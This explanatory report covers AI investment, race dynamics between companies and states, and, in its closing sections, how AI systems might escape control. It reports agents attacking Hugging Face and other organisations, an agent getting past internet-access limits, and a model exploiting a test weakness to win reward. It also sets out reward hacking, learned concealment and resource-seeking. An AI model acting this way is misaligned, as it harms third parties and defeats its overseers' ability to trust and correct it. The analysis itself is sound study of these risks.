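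Todd extrapolates from a few months of ratings by Anthropic's own models and assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first. The Kirgis test suggests otherwise, since the agents managed the engineering but failed on judgement. If judgement is the hard part, the share of work that Claude leads could climb quickly to 80 or 90 percent and then stay there for years, with progress still limited by how fast people work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, concludes only that AI is helping researchers build better AI faster and that no obvious obstacle will prevent further acceleration over the next year.

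## How does investment keep AI development going?

METR found no shortage of computing power inside Anthropic that would hold back progress over the next year. That will stay true only while someone keeps paying for more chips, buildings and electricity. The money moves in a cycle:

1. Investors and lenders supply capital.
2. Technology companies use it to buy chips, build data centres and secure electricity.
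3. AI developers use the chips to train better models and to run them for customers.
4. Customers pay to use the models.
5. The developers spend this revenue on more computing, and its growth persuades investors to supply more capital.

Todd calls this a flywheel. It can keep turning without profits, because investors will cover losses today if they expect large enough profits later. Their expectations are very high. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic told prospective shareholders of a forecast that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the forecast was probably too low. For comparison, the world's output last year was $118 trillion.

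### Spending on chips and data centres

The four largest data centre operators are Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. In the spring they planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that by October their plans totalled $720 billion to $740 billion. Amazon alone expected to spend $220 billion. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

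Computing power should grow faster than spending because chips improve. Todd notes that the price of computing has historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as it did the year before. At that rate, 1.8 times the money would buy about 2.5 times as much new computing power. But in early 2026 the price of renting chips rose by 30 percent in four months, so some of the extra money may have gone to higher prices.

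Until recently the four companies could easily pay for all this out of their other businesses. According to a Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, their operations brought in $498 billion in cash during the first nine months of 2026, and they invested $496.7 billion. A year earlier they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025.

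The companies are therefore turning to outside investors. They and the cloud company Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet also plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

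OpenAI is a private company, so most of what outsiders know about its revenue comes from press reports. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The article attributes that figure to unnamed people, although OpenAI's chief financial officer has said publicly that the company ended the third quarter close to $50 billion. In September, Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, also from unnamed sources. The two reports can't easily both be right. Annualised revenue is partly a projection from recent usage, so a busy few weeks can inflate it.

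Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from its filings with the US securities regulator. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). About $17 billion came in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. But growth is slowing. Revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, then rose by about 45 percent in the third.

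Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge. The company had financed itself partly with notes that convert into shares. When its valuation rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. The operating losses in the table below are a better comparison of the two businesses. They come from Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times.

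| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | about $50 billion | about $68 billion |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought) | about $1.5 trillion (at its offer price) |
| Computing commitments | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | about $900 billion, much of it running to 2045 |

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 percent above their offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell below the offer price before recovering. OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December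 it was still looking for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

Some of the investors are also suppliers. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes a separate $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares to business partners that include Nvidia, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell chips or computing to Anthropic, so part of their investment can return to them as sales. Such deals let the cycle run faster than customers' spending alone would allow. They also mean a supplier could lose both its investment and a major customer if a developer failed.

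### Does the revenue cover the cost?

Suppose the four big companies spend $725 billion on building in 2026 and write it off in equal parts over five years. That costs them $145 billion a year before power and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $118 billion a year at their latest rates, so their entire revenue wouldn't cover the annual write-off on that one year of building.

Each further year of building adds to the annual cost. On the same assumptions, the $410 billion from 2025 costs $82 billion a year, which brings the total to $227 billion. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That would add $233 billion a year, for a total of $460 billion.

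This comparison makes the investment look worse than it is. Not all the spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and all four companies run businesses that needed data centres long before chatbots. If three-quarters of the 2026 spending is for AI, its yearly cost falls from $145 billion to $109 billion. Buildings and power connections also last much longer than five years. And AI brings in money that doesn't pass through OpenAI or Anthropic, for example when other firms rent chips from Amazon's cloud division, whose revenue grew by 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter. (Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic, so adding the two together would count the same dollars twice.)

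AI developers have to pay for staff and research out of their revenue. For the investment to pay off, AI revenue probably has to grow several times over within a few years. Anthropic's growth shows that this is possible. OpenAI told investors it expects $105 billion in revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026, but its lack of growth in the autumn makes that harder to believe.

### Why committed money resists a slowdown

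Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The SpaceXAI contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI more than $9 billion over three months even if it paused training.

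Customers, by contrast, mostly pay for what they use and can leave. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic itself warns that, because of this mismatch, it could run short of cash and default on financing agreements if revenue grows more slowly than expected. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 come to $70.7 billion, slightly more than its current annualised revenue. It has large cash reserves, so it isn't in immediate danger, but its revenue must grow to cover its computing bills.

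A developer that pauses training can still earn revenue, because it can use the idle chips to serve customers with its existing models. But customers may lose interest if those models don't improve. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled when customers were lukewarm about GPT-6.2, and by November annualised revenue was nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast. If one disappointing model can hurt sales this much in two months, executives have reason to fear that a year without a better model would do more damage.

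Debt adds to the pressure because lenders must be paid interest whether or not progress continues. Shareholders expect growth too. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations are more than 20 times their annualised revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect much larger sales. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote impatient shareholders on most matters because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes, but the company must still honour its contracts. When Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety requires and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

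homosabiens, in *Deadly by Default*, makes a more general argument. Each improvement lets a developer sell to more people or charge for harder work, so there is always more money to make and no point at which stopping pays. The same incentives affect judgement. People who profit from the next step will tend to believe sincerely that it is still too early to worry. The argument depends on each step earning more than it costs, however, and GPT-6.2 suggests that this isn't guaranteed.

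Developers are not the only ones who depend on AI investment. Oracle and Nvidia rely on OpenAI as a major customer, and the four big companies' planned spending equals about 0.6 percent of world output. A government that ordered a slowdown would cut orders for chip makers and builders, and probably lower the value of its citizens' savings. A government might even rescue a failing AI company. Investors who count on a rescue take bigger risks, an effect economists call charity hazard. This account of how governments will behave is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the pressure on companies.

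### Do companies want a slowdown so they can spend less?

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his argument that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them to make AI safer. Anthropic owes about $900 billion for computing, so readers may reasonably suspect that Amodei would like to spend less without losing customers to rivals who spend more. Observer mentions the company's growing costs alongside his appeal but doesn't accuse him of this motive.

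The suspicion has some support. An industry-wide slowdown would save Anthropic money without weakening its position. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will let outside evaluators in even if other companies don't, but expects any slowdown to cover the whole industry. However, an honest supporter of a slowdown might do the same if he thought that slowing down alone would achieve nothing.

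Anthropic's spending doesn't fit the suspicion well. Its large contracts mean that training more slowly would save little in the next few years. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was only $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). It also kept buying after Amodei's appeal. The Financial Times reported a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators in late September, which Reuters could not verify. OpenAI, with much larger losses, would have a better financial reason to want a cheaper race. A selfish motive wouldn't make the case for slowing down wrong, but it is a good reason to look at whether a company accepts limits that go against its own interests.

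### Does investment make AI more dangerous?

If dangerous capabilities are coming, more investment brings them sooner. Whether it also makes developers careless depends on which failures cost them money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets press companies to prevent small risks and accidents that harm their own customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm everyone else. For example, a developer will fix a coding assistant that deletes files every week because customers complain and leave, but it gets no complaints about a disaster that has never happened.

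A company also can't lose more than it owns. Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" when it could cause more harm than it could pay for. In an invented example, a company worth $1.5 trillion has a model with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $30 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $300 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is 1 percent of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Shareholders would therefore lose money on a safeguard that removed the risk for $50 billion a year, even though it would prevent far more damage than it cost. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Shareholders have more reason to fix a fault that does $1 billion of damage ten times a year, because the company can pay the whole $10 billion and would save money if the repair cost less than that.

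The usual reply is that customers, insurers and investors demand safety as well. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, and such customers care about security. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* tells investors that a safety failure can lead to lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry.

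These pressures may also help with some of the larger dangers. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer has reason to investigate, because the break-in is a commercial embarrassment and an early warning of worse incidents. But customers are far better at judging whether a product works than whether its successor might escape control. Morningstar also advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what the company earns from its best models, treating safety partly as a cost. If an accident at one company damages the whole industry's reputation, that company bears only part of the harm.

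Anthropic's share sale is a small test of how much investors care about the dangers of AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company told investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. This doesn't prove they were indifferent, because companies that go public routinely list every risk they can think of, and investors may have read the warning as a formality. But even an investor who believed it would have had little to gain by not buying, since a global catastrophe would destroy his other savings too.

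Insurance could in principle correct the incentive, because an insurer that had to pay for disasters would charge reckless developers more. But ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic risks, so Trout wants governments to make developers buy cover for them from a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by the few developers it insures. He works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in the idea, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

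### When money becomes the brake

The cycle can also run backwards. If revenue disappoints, investors supply less capital, developers buy less computing, and models improve more slowly. There were signs of this in the autumn of 2026, when the four big companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. The investor Gavin Ezekowitz told Moran that the market may be moving on from investment in "compute at any cost". So far the companies have hardly changed their plans. Their combined guidance for 2026 fell only from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October.

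Even that small reduction came from a shortage of supply. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Anthropic relies on chips from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, and it warns that natural disasters, tension with China, trade restrictions or power cuts could interrupt the supply. It also warns that public opposition to data centres could limit its access to electricity and water. A shortage slows the growth of computing capacity, but it also raises the price of existing capacity, which makes building more of it more profitable. Companies can work around some shortages, for instance by using gas-fired generators to power a data centre that is waiting for a grid connection. A war over Taiwan would be much harder to work around, because nobody can quickly replace its chip factories.

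A market crash would hit new construction first. Companies that depend on outside money would have to cancel data centres or renegotiate contracts, and the next, larger training runs might be delayed for years. OpenAI would be more exposed than Anthropic, but it reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would cover its operating losses of $13.5 billion a quarter for over two years, though its growing commitments could use up the money sooner. Microsoft's other businesses still bring in more cash than it invests.

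Trained models, the knowledge of how to build them, and the data centres would all survive a crash in AI investment. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, its creditors would probably sell or rent out the chips cheaply to whoever still had money. Researchers could keep improving software on the existing machines. Safety work might suffer more than capabilities, because a developer close to bankruptcy has little left to lose in a lawsuit and a strong reason to release its next product early.

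## Why do companies and countries not slow down on their own?

Developers keep going partly for money and partly because of competition, which can keep even a developer that would prefer to slow down from doing so. A column in Financial Express gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI spending six more months on safety tests while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed. OpenAI could lose its lead, and the world might be little safer, because another developer would soon release a similar model.

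Companies and countries face a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each has a reason not to. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. People who worry about AI disagree about whether the race has this form. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, where one framing treated recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma and some participants explicitly rejected the comparison.

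### A race between two players

Two sides each choose to go slowly or to race. The prize is worth 100. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, and a lone racer takes it all. A disaster would cost each side an amount *L*. Its probability is 5 percent if both go slowly, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. One side's expected payoff is its share of the prize minus its expected loss:

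| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 50 − 0.05L | 0 − 0.15L |
| Race | 100 − 0.15L | 50 − 0.20L |

If the rival goes slowly, racing wins an extra 50 and adds 10 percentage points of risk, so it pays when 0.10*L* is less than 50, or *L* is below 500. If the rival races, racing still wins an extra 50 but adds only 5 points of risk, so it pays when *L* is below 1,000. That gives three different games:

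- Below 500, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides race, although both would do better if both went slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 500 and 1,000, each side does best by copying the other. "Slow, slow" and "race, race" are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma.
- Above 1,000, going slowly is the better choice whatever the rival does.

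The next table gives one side's payoffs for a value of *L* in each range.

| L | Both slow | Race alone | Slow alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 70 | −30 | 10 | Both race |
| 700 | 15 | −5 | −105 | −90 | Both slow, or both race |
| 1,200 | −10 | −80 | −180 | −190 | Both slow |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other to go slowly. When *L* is 700, going slowly leaves a side 20 better off than racing if its rival also goes slowly, and 15 worse off if the rival races. Going slowly is therefore the better bet if the chance that the rival goes slowly is above 15/35, or about 43 percent. In general, that chance must be above 1,000/*L* − 1, which is 67 percent when *L* is 600 but only 11 percent when *L* is 900.

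The prize and the probabilities are the same in all three rows of the table. Only the loss from a disaster differs, so which game the players are in depends on how bad they believe a disaster would be. They may also disagree about this, and one unworried company can then lead several worried ones to race. A company that puts *L* at 300 will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts *L* at 700 would go slowly if the first company did too, but if it knows what the first company believes, it will also race.

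Each side's choice depends on how much risk its own racing adds. Someone who thinks disaster is 90 percent likely whatever they do has no more reason to hold back than someone who sees no danger at all. The example also assumes that the first racer adds more risk than the second. If the probabilities were 5, 10 and 20 percent, then for values between 500 and 1,000 each side would do best to race only if the other held back, as in the game of chicken.

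An *L* of 500 means a disaster is five times as bad as winning the whole prize is good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably set *L* far higher. But people also disagree about the probabilities, and halving all of them has the same effect as halving *L*. At the FAR.AI event, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had quite different outcomes in mind. If people who study the subject differ this much, rival companies and governments are unlikely to agree on *L* by themselves.

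### How competition wears down safety

Real developers can choose from more than two speeds and cut their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

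Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

For *n* teams, the probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the probability is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the hostility *e* between two teams reduces it to zero.

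The most surprising result is that the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two hostile teams know exactly how capable they both are, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. This weakens the case for having companies reveal more about their progress, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

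The model assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome for everyone, and that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. It also treats a disaster as no worse than a victory by the most hated rival. A team that fears extinction more than defeat would cut safety less than the teams in the model do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a repeated game in which the unsafe choice pays more in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who always choose safety expect to earn 59 each. Two players who never choose it expect to earn 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so they do worse than the safe pair once the risk of ruin passes about 13 percent. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development fits the idea that the losing side has the most to gain from a gamble. In the game,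 however, the risk falls on the player who takes it, and people may be less careful with a risk they share with everyone.

### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

In the worked example, a high enough *L* makes both sides slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He models two rivals close to deploying AGI. The one who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss *D*. If the follower gets none of the prize, the payoffs are:

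Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *π* is 80 percent, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But the expected loss from disaster is 100, so the leader comes out ahead only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Between those two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both sides race even though each expects to lose by it. If *D* doubles to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower limit stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger without deterring anyone.

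The two models reach different results because Tan assumes that holding back doesn't reduce the risk, since the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system. If the probability of disaster were the same in every box of the worked example, racing would always be the better choice there too. In Tan's formula for *π*, a system becomes safer the longer researchers work on it, so both sides would gain by waiting. But his players compare their options at a single moment, so his result describes the last days of a race better than the years before it. He makes a similar distinction when he discusses a RAND model of the decision to start racing. In that model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, restraint becomes stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

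Tan also considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and the rival's at 70, and the other numbers stay the same, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it thinks it is preventing a more dangerous deployment. The greater the disaster it fears, the stronger this motive becomes. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Several rivals can all believe they are the safest, even though at most one of them can be right.

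*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured relative to the value of a safe win, set at 1. There are four kinds of outcome: both states race; both pause; racing together and pausing together are both stable, and trust determines which occurs; or the leading state pauses while the one behind races to overtake it.

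If two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once *C* exceeds about 1.6. Once *C* exceeds about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the other state races. These figures assume little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state has less reason to sprint when sprinting may not win the race. The thresholds also fall if the winner's advantage is smaller.

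These are low thresholds for a catastrophe that might include extinction. But the model makes pausing very attractive, because a state that pauses takes no risk and might still win the prize safely later. In reality, safety research might fail, or a pause might end before the research succeeds. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, the safety summits of 2023 and 2024, and President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that governments see the danger as increasingly serious, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two members of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed.

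Another weakness of the models is that they treat each state as one rational player. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US government also has to win an election every four years, and may choose a policy that helps it win even if a different policy would be better for the country.

### Do states have reason to trust each other?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. They believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. The paper gives three reasons why anyone who holds both beliefs should be afraid of a race, without arguing that either belief is true.

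First, a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Second, an AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own developers if they lost control of it. Only very rapid progress would give one state such a lead, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the AI. Third, a system that gave a state power over its rivals would also give whoever controlled it power over everyone else in that state, so a democracy that won the race could still stop being democratic.

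Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and being left behind 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This threshold is much lower than the 43 percent in the worked example, and the difference comes entirely from how bad they think a race would be.

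They also explain why a state might knowingly accept a risk to human survival. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will go ahead. A promise from China wouldn't help unless the United States could verify that China was keeping it, so their case for restraint depends on verification.

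*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) identifies three risks: that a rival wins, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI altogether. Rendall et al. are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and an AI visibly improving itself might provoke the same reaction.

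They also dispute the common belief that a race is already under way, writing that "China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". So far they see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American companies and commentators created almost all of the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Some of them benefit from it, because a foreign threat is a good argument against regulation.

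Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, which is evidence against the claim. A company's plan isn't national policy, but the American race also consists mostly of companies. The claim reasonably describes what China says and visibly does. China could still have a secret programme, which the qualification "at least in public" allows for, or change its mind later.

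Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it believes the United States is racing. In the worked example, this can happen whenever *L* is between 500 and 1,000. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will race too, which gives the rival a good reason to do the same.

### The case for racing

The Trump administration says the United States is in an AI race it must win. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", and Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026, after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August that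 policy should "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A commentator at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training frontier models, also wants the United States to win but has a different idea of how. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the race, and blamed high energy costs and regulation in the West. Nvidia then published a statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that America should win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". The company therefore wants to sell chips in China too, so that Chinese developers keep using American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this view because it earns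 money from every competitor, but a country does gain influence when everyone uses its technology.

The administration has partly agreed and allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected superintelligence to give the winner complete military dominance would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips to build it. Katzke and Futerman distinguish racing to superintelligence from trying to keep a general technological lead, and official American policy looks more like the second. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as an industry will set *L* low, and in the worked example racing is then the correct choice. They disagree with people who want to slow down largely about how dangerous the technology is.

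Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted the danger but still wanted to race. He argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can give up some of it to work on safety when necessary, whereas a country level with its rival can't. This is the best argument for racing, because it offers a way to slow down later without losing. But the plan only works if the leading country recognises when to slow down and wants to do so.

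Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would do nothing while its rival pulled ahead, or that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety. They also quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials could come to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control rather than fall behind. Wang, a Meta executive, doubted in November that humanity could control unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

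### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards for its models. The third version, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new rule is close to Aschenbrenner's idea. It also limits how long a pause can last, because rivals keep working during the pause and Anthropic can resume once its lead has shrunk enough. The most safety-minded of the large developers decided not to promise to stop alone, which supports the claim that rivalry prevents restraint.

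Within six months, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack, and concern about the model's hacking ability |
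| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From late September, until it had better safeguards | An agent had got past limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

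The details of the summer pauses come mainly from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies disagree about the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India attributes it to the agent that got past its limits on 20 September, while the Associated Press links it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. A Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters relayed on 28 September, made public the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

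The interruptions didn't visibly slow progress or delay new products, though progress might have been faster without them. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, and launched GPT-6.2 later in the autumn. The GPT-6.2 launch doesn't show when OpenAI resumed the training it paused in September, because the company could have mostly finished the model before the pause. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled also covers these months.

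The pauses show that a company can slow down alone. The best example is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned product, when it badly needed more revenue. But the pauses are weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry keeps the whole field moving. Most of the pauses for which an end date is known lasted a few weeks, and each covered only part of the company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at about the same time, so neither fell far behind the other.

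They also had a selfish reason to stop. When a company's agents break into someone else's computers, the company faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. This cost doesn't cancel out in Tan's model, because only the leader bears it. In the worked example with *L* at 200, both sides race when there is no such cost. If racing also carries an expected private cost of 45, a company that races gains 50 of the prize but loses a total of 65 against a slow rival or 55 against a racing one, so going slowly is the better choice either way.

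This fits Trout's argument that companies guard much more against harm they would pay for themselves than against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone. No pause in 2026 tested whether a company would hold back alone to prevent such a catastrophe. A better test would be whether a company would withhold a profitable model for a year because of a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, while a competitor sold an equally good one.

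## Why might the systems built this way escape human control?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get a good score on a test, though OpenAI never asked them to attack it. This is roughly how people who fear a loss of control expect it to start. They argue that an AI system could escape control without hating people if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers or users want, and too capable for them to correct.

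### From a score to a goal

The argument has five steps:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.
2. The score only approximates what people want.
3. A more capable system finds more ways to score well without doing the task.
4. Penalties for cheating can teach the system to hide it.
5. Whatever goal the system ends up with, having resources and staying switched on will usually help.

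The second and third steps lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. If a call centre pays its staff for each call they finish, some will hang up on customers with difficult problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by hitting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Newer systems find less obvious shortcuts. OpenAI told one agent to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a previously unknown weakness in the testing system and, after briefly considering whether this was allowed, copied the original software and received a high reward.

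Developers can penalise the cheating they detect, but an invented example shows how this may go wrong. Suppose a correct-looking answer scores 1, a failure scores 0 and a detected cheat scores −1. The model can solve a hard task honestly 30 percent of the time. It can also cheat, which always produces a correct-looking answer. The checker detects 90 percent of crude cheats but only 10 percent of subtle ones.

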